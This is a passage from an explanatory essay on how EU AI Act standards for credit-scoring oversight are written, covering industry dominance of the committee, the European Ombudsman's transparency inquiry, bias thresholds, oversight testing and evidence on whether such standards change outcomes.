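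The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire that seems to contradict this, suggesting that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may cover different people or classify the same people differently. For example, counting the 24 consultants as independents would lower the corporate share from 55% to 38%. But a consultant may be working for a technology company, and outsiders cannot check. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not whom the expert works for. The Commission has no official figures of its own.

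Companies' strong presence is partly reasonable, because they will have to apply the standards and they employ many of the people who understand the systems. Among the other participants, an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on quality management, a consumer organisation has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a group on making the committee more inclusive. The EU pays for some of this participation. ETUC receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. The whole amount would barely pay for a handful of full-time specialists, whereas a large technology company can assign people to any draft that interests it.

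In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants to disclose their clients, and the committee to release its minutes and working documents. The Commission replied that standards have no legal effect until it cites them, so the public's right to read the law doesn't extend to drafts. It added that disclosure would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests.

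That reply is legally plausible but misses the point of the complaint. By the time the Commission cites a standard, the experts have already made the choices that matter to Pires. In a May 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman still saw problems with transparency, since the public could see neither agendas nor minutes.

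The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. But Anjinho also suggested ways to increase transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the suggestions public. The Commission doesn't have to follow them.

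More open meetings would make it easier to see who argued for what, but would not settle whether such a committee should interpret fundamental rights at all. Galvagna (2023) argues in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to do this. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in product safety rules "might appear as a new challenge". It notes that it reviews standards before citing them. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament and national governments can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission can also write its own specifications if a standard is inadequate.

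These controls let elected institutions correct a bad standard if they notice the problem. Committee members from consumer organisations might notice it sooner, which is a practical reason to appoint more of them.

### How large a gap is too large

American employment guidelines from 1978 contain a benchmark called the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, the authorities generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. A European standard on bias could adopt a similar benchmark, which would give auditors a figure to compare across banks.

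If a bank approves 76% of applicants from the majority and 62% from an ethnic minority, the minority's approval rate is about 82% of the majority's, just above the 80% benchmark. If the committee chose 85% instead, the bank would fail. Measurement cannot determine which figure is right, because the choice depends on how much disadvantage a society accepts in return for how much lending. Courts applying the Race Equality Directive have no fixed percentage and ask whether the bank could justify the difference.

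A standards committee could avoid setting a threshold by requiring each firm to choose and document its own. This would keep the committee within its mandate but leave the political decision to the firm, and auditors could then check only whether the firm had met its own target. Legislators are better placed to choose the threshold, at least for uses such as credit and welfare. The standard could then specify how to measure compliance.

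A fixed benchmark also gives people a target. To meet an 85% benchmark, the bank would need three more approvals per hundred minority applicants. It can look for good borrowers its system has missed or approve people who are just over the risk limit. Both raise the approval rate to 65%, but approving the riskier applicants only to reach the figure leaves more people with debts they can't repay.

### What a standard can settle

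Some parts of human oversight are easy to describe in a standard, while others need someone who knows the case or has to answer for the choice:

| Part of oversight | What a standard could specify | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | When the officer opened the file, whether she had already seen the score, and what she decided | Whether she really considered what she read |
| Training | The topics, and practice on files with known errors | Whether to set the score aside for a festival technician |
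| Override tests | How many files to test, how to choose them and what counts as a correct reversal | How many missed errors are too many |
| Error rates by group | Definitions, sample sizes and how often to report | Which groups to compare and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Adoption | A written justification before the purchase | Whether software should decide at all |

Standardising the tests would probably help most. Suppose a bank's officers miss 10% of the wrongful refusals in one group and 20% in another. With the usual statistical test, the bank needs about 200 wrongly refused files from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 50 from each, it would fail to detect the difference about seven times in ten, and could then truthfully report no significant gap. A minimum sample size would stop banks from relying on samples that small, and setting one would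 not require prior agreement on a theory of fairness.

A standard can't make every bank give Pires the same answer, nor should it. Two banks might use the same well-tested system, but one might refuse anyone above a 6% risk while the other accepts up to 10%, so only the second would lend to Pires. Banks can legitimately differ in how much risk they accept, and this gives applicants another chance.

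Too much uniformity could take away a wrongly refused applicant's chance of being accepted elsewhere. If five banks use different systems and each has a 40% chance of wrongly refusing a given seasonal worker, all five will refuse her only about once in a hundred times, provided their mistakes are independent. If all five buy the same system, she has a 40% chance of being refused everywhere. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan examined this danger in 2021 under the name "algorithmic monoculture". A standard for tests and records carries little of this risk. The risk is greater if a standard prescribes which data a score should use, or is so expensive to meet that only a few suppliers remain.

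### Evidence on outcomes

Nobody can yet know whether the EU's AI standards will change decisions about people. The only one in force is a few weeks old, and the duties it supports don't start until December 2027. The evidence from elsewhere is indirect.

New York City has required independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must publish the results, including selection rates by sex and ethnic group, so the law is a test of whether comparable audits make employers behave better. A team led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18 of them. The others may still have complied, because the law lets employers decide whether their software is covered. A European standard for high-risk systems would have a similar weakness if providers could avoid it by arguing that their products are not high-risk.

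Quality management has a longer record. In a 2010 study, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, a general quality standard. The adopters survived longer and grew faster than similar companies without it. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Better organised companies may be more likely to adopt a standard, so the standard may not explain all of these differences. If EN 18286 has comparable effects, it could benefit software firms more clearly than loan applicants.

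The American sentencing guidelines offer the best evidence that shared rules make decisions more alike. Differences between judges grew sharply once the guidelines stopped being binding. But the guidelines governed the sentence itself, while the European standards will mostly govern how a provider designs, tests and documents a system, so the standards are likely to have a weaker effect on the final decision.

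Regulators could test whether common standards make outcomes fairer by asking a group of banks to re-examine a random sample of refusals now, using the same definitions, and count the mistakes among women, men, seasonal workers and other groups. They could repeat this a year after the duties begin and compare banks whose suppliers follow the new standards with those whose suppliers do not. The first round has to take place before December 2027, because afterwards nobody will be able to reconstruct how the banks performed without the standards.
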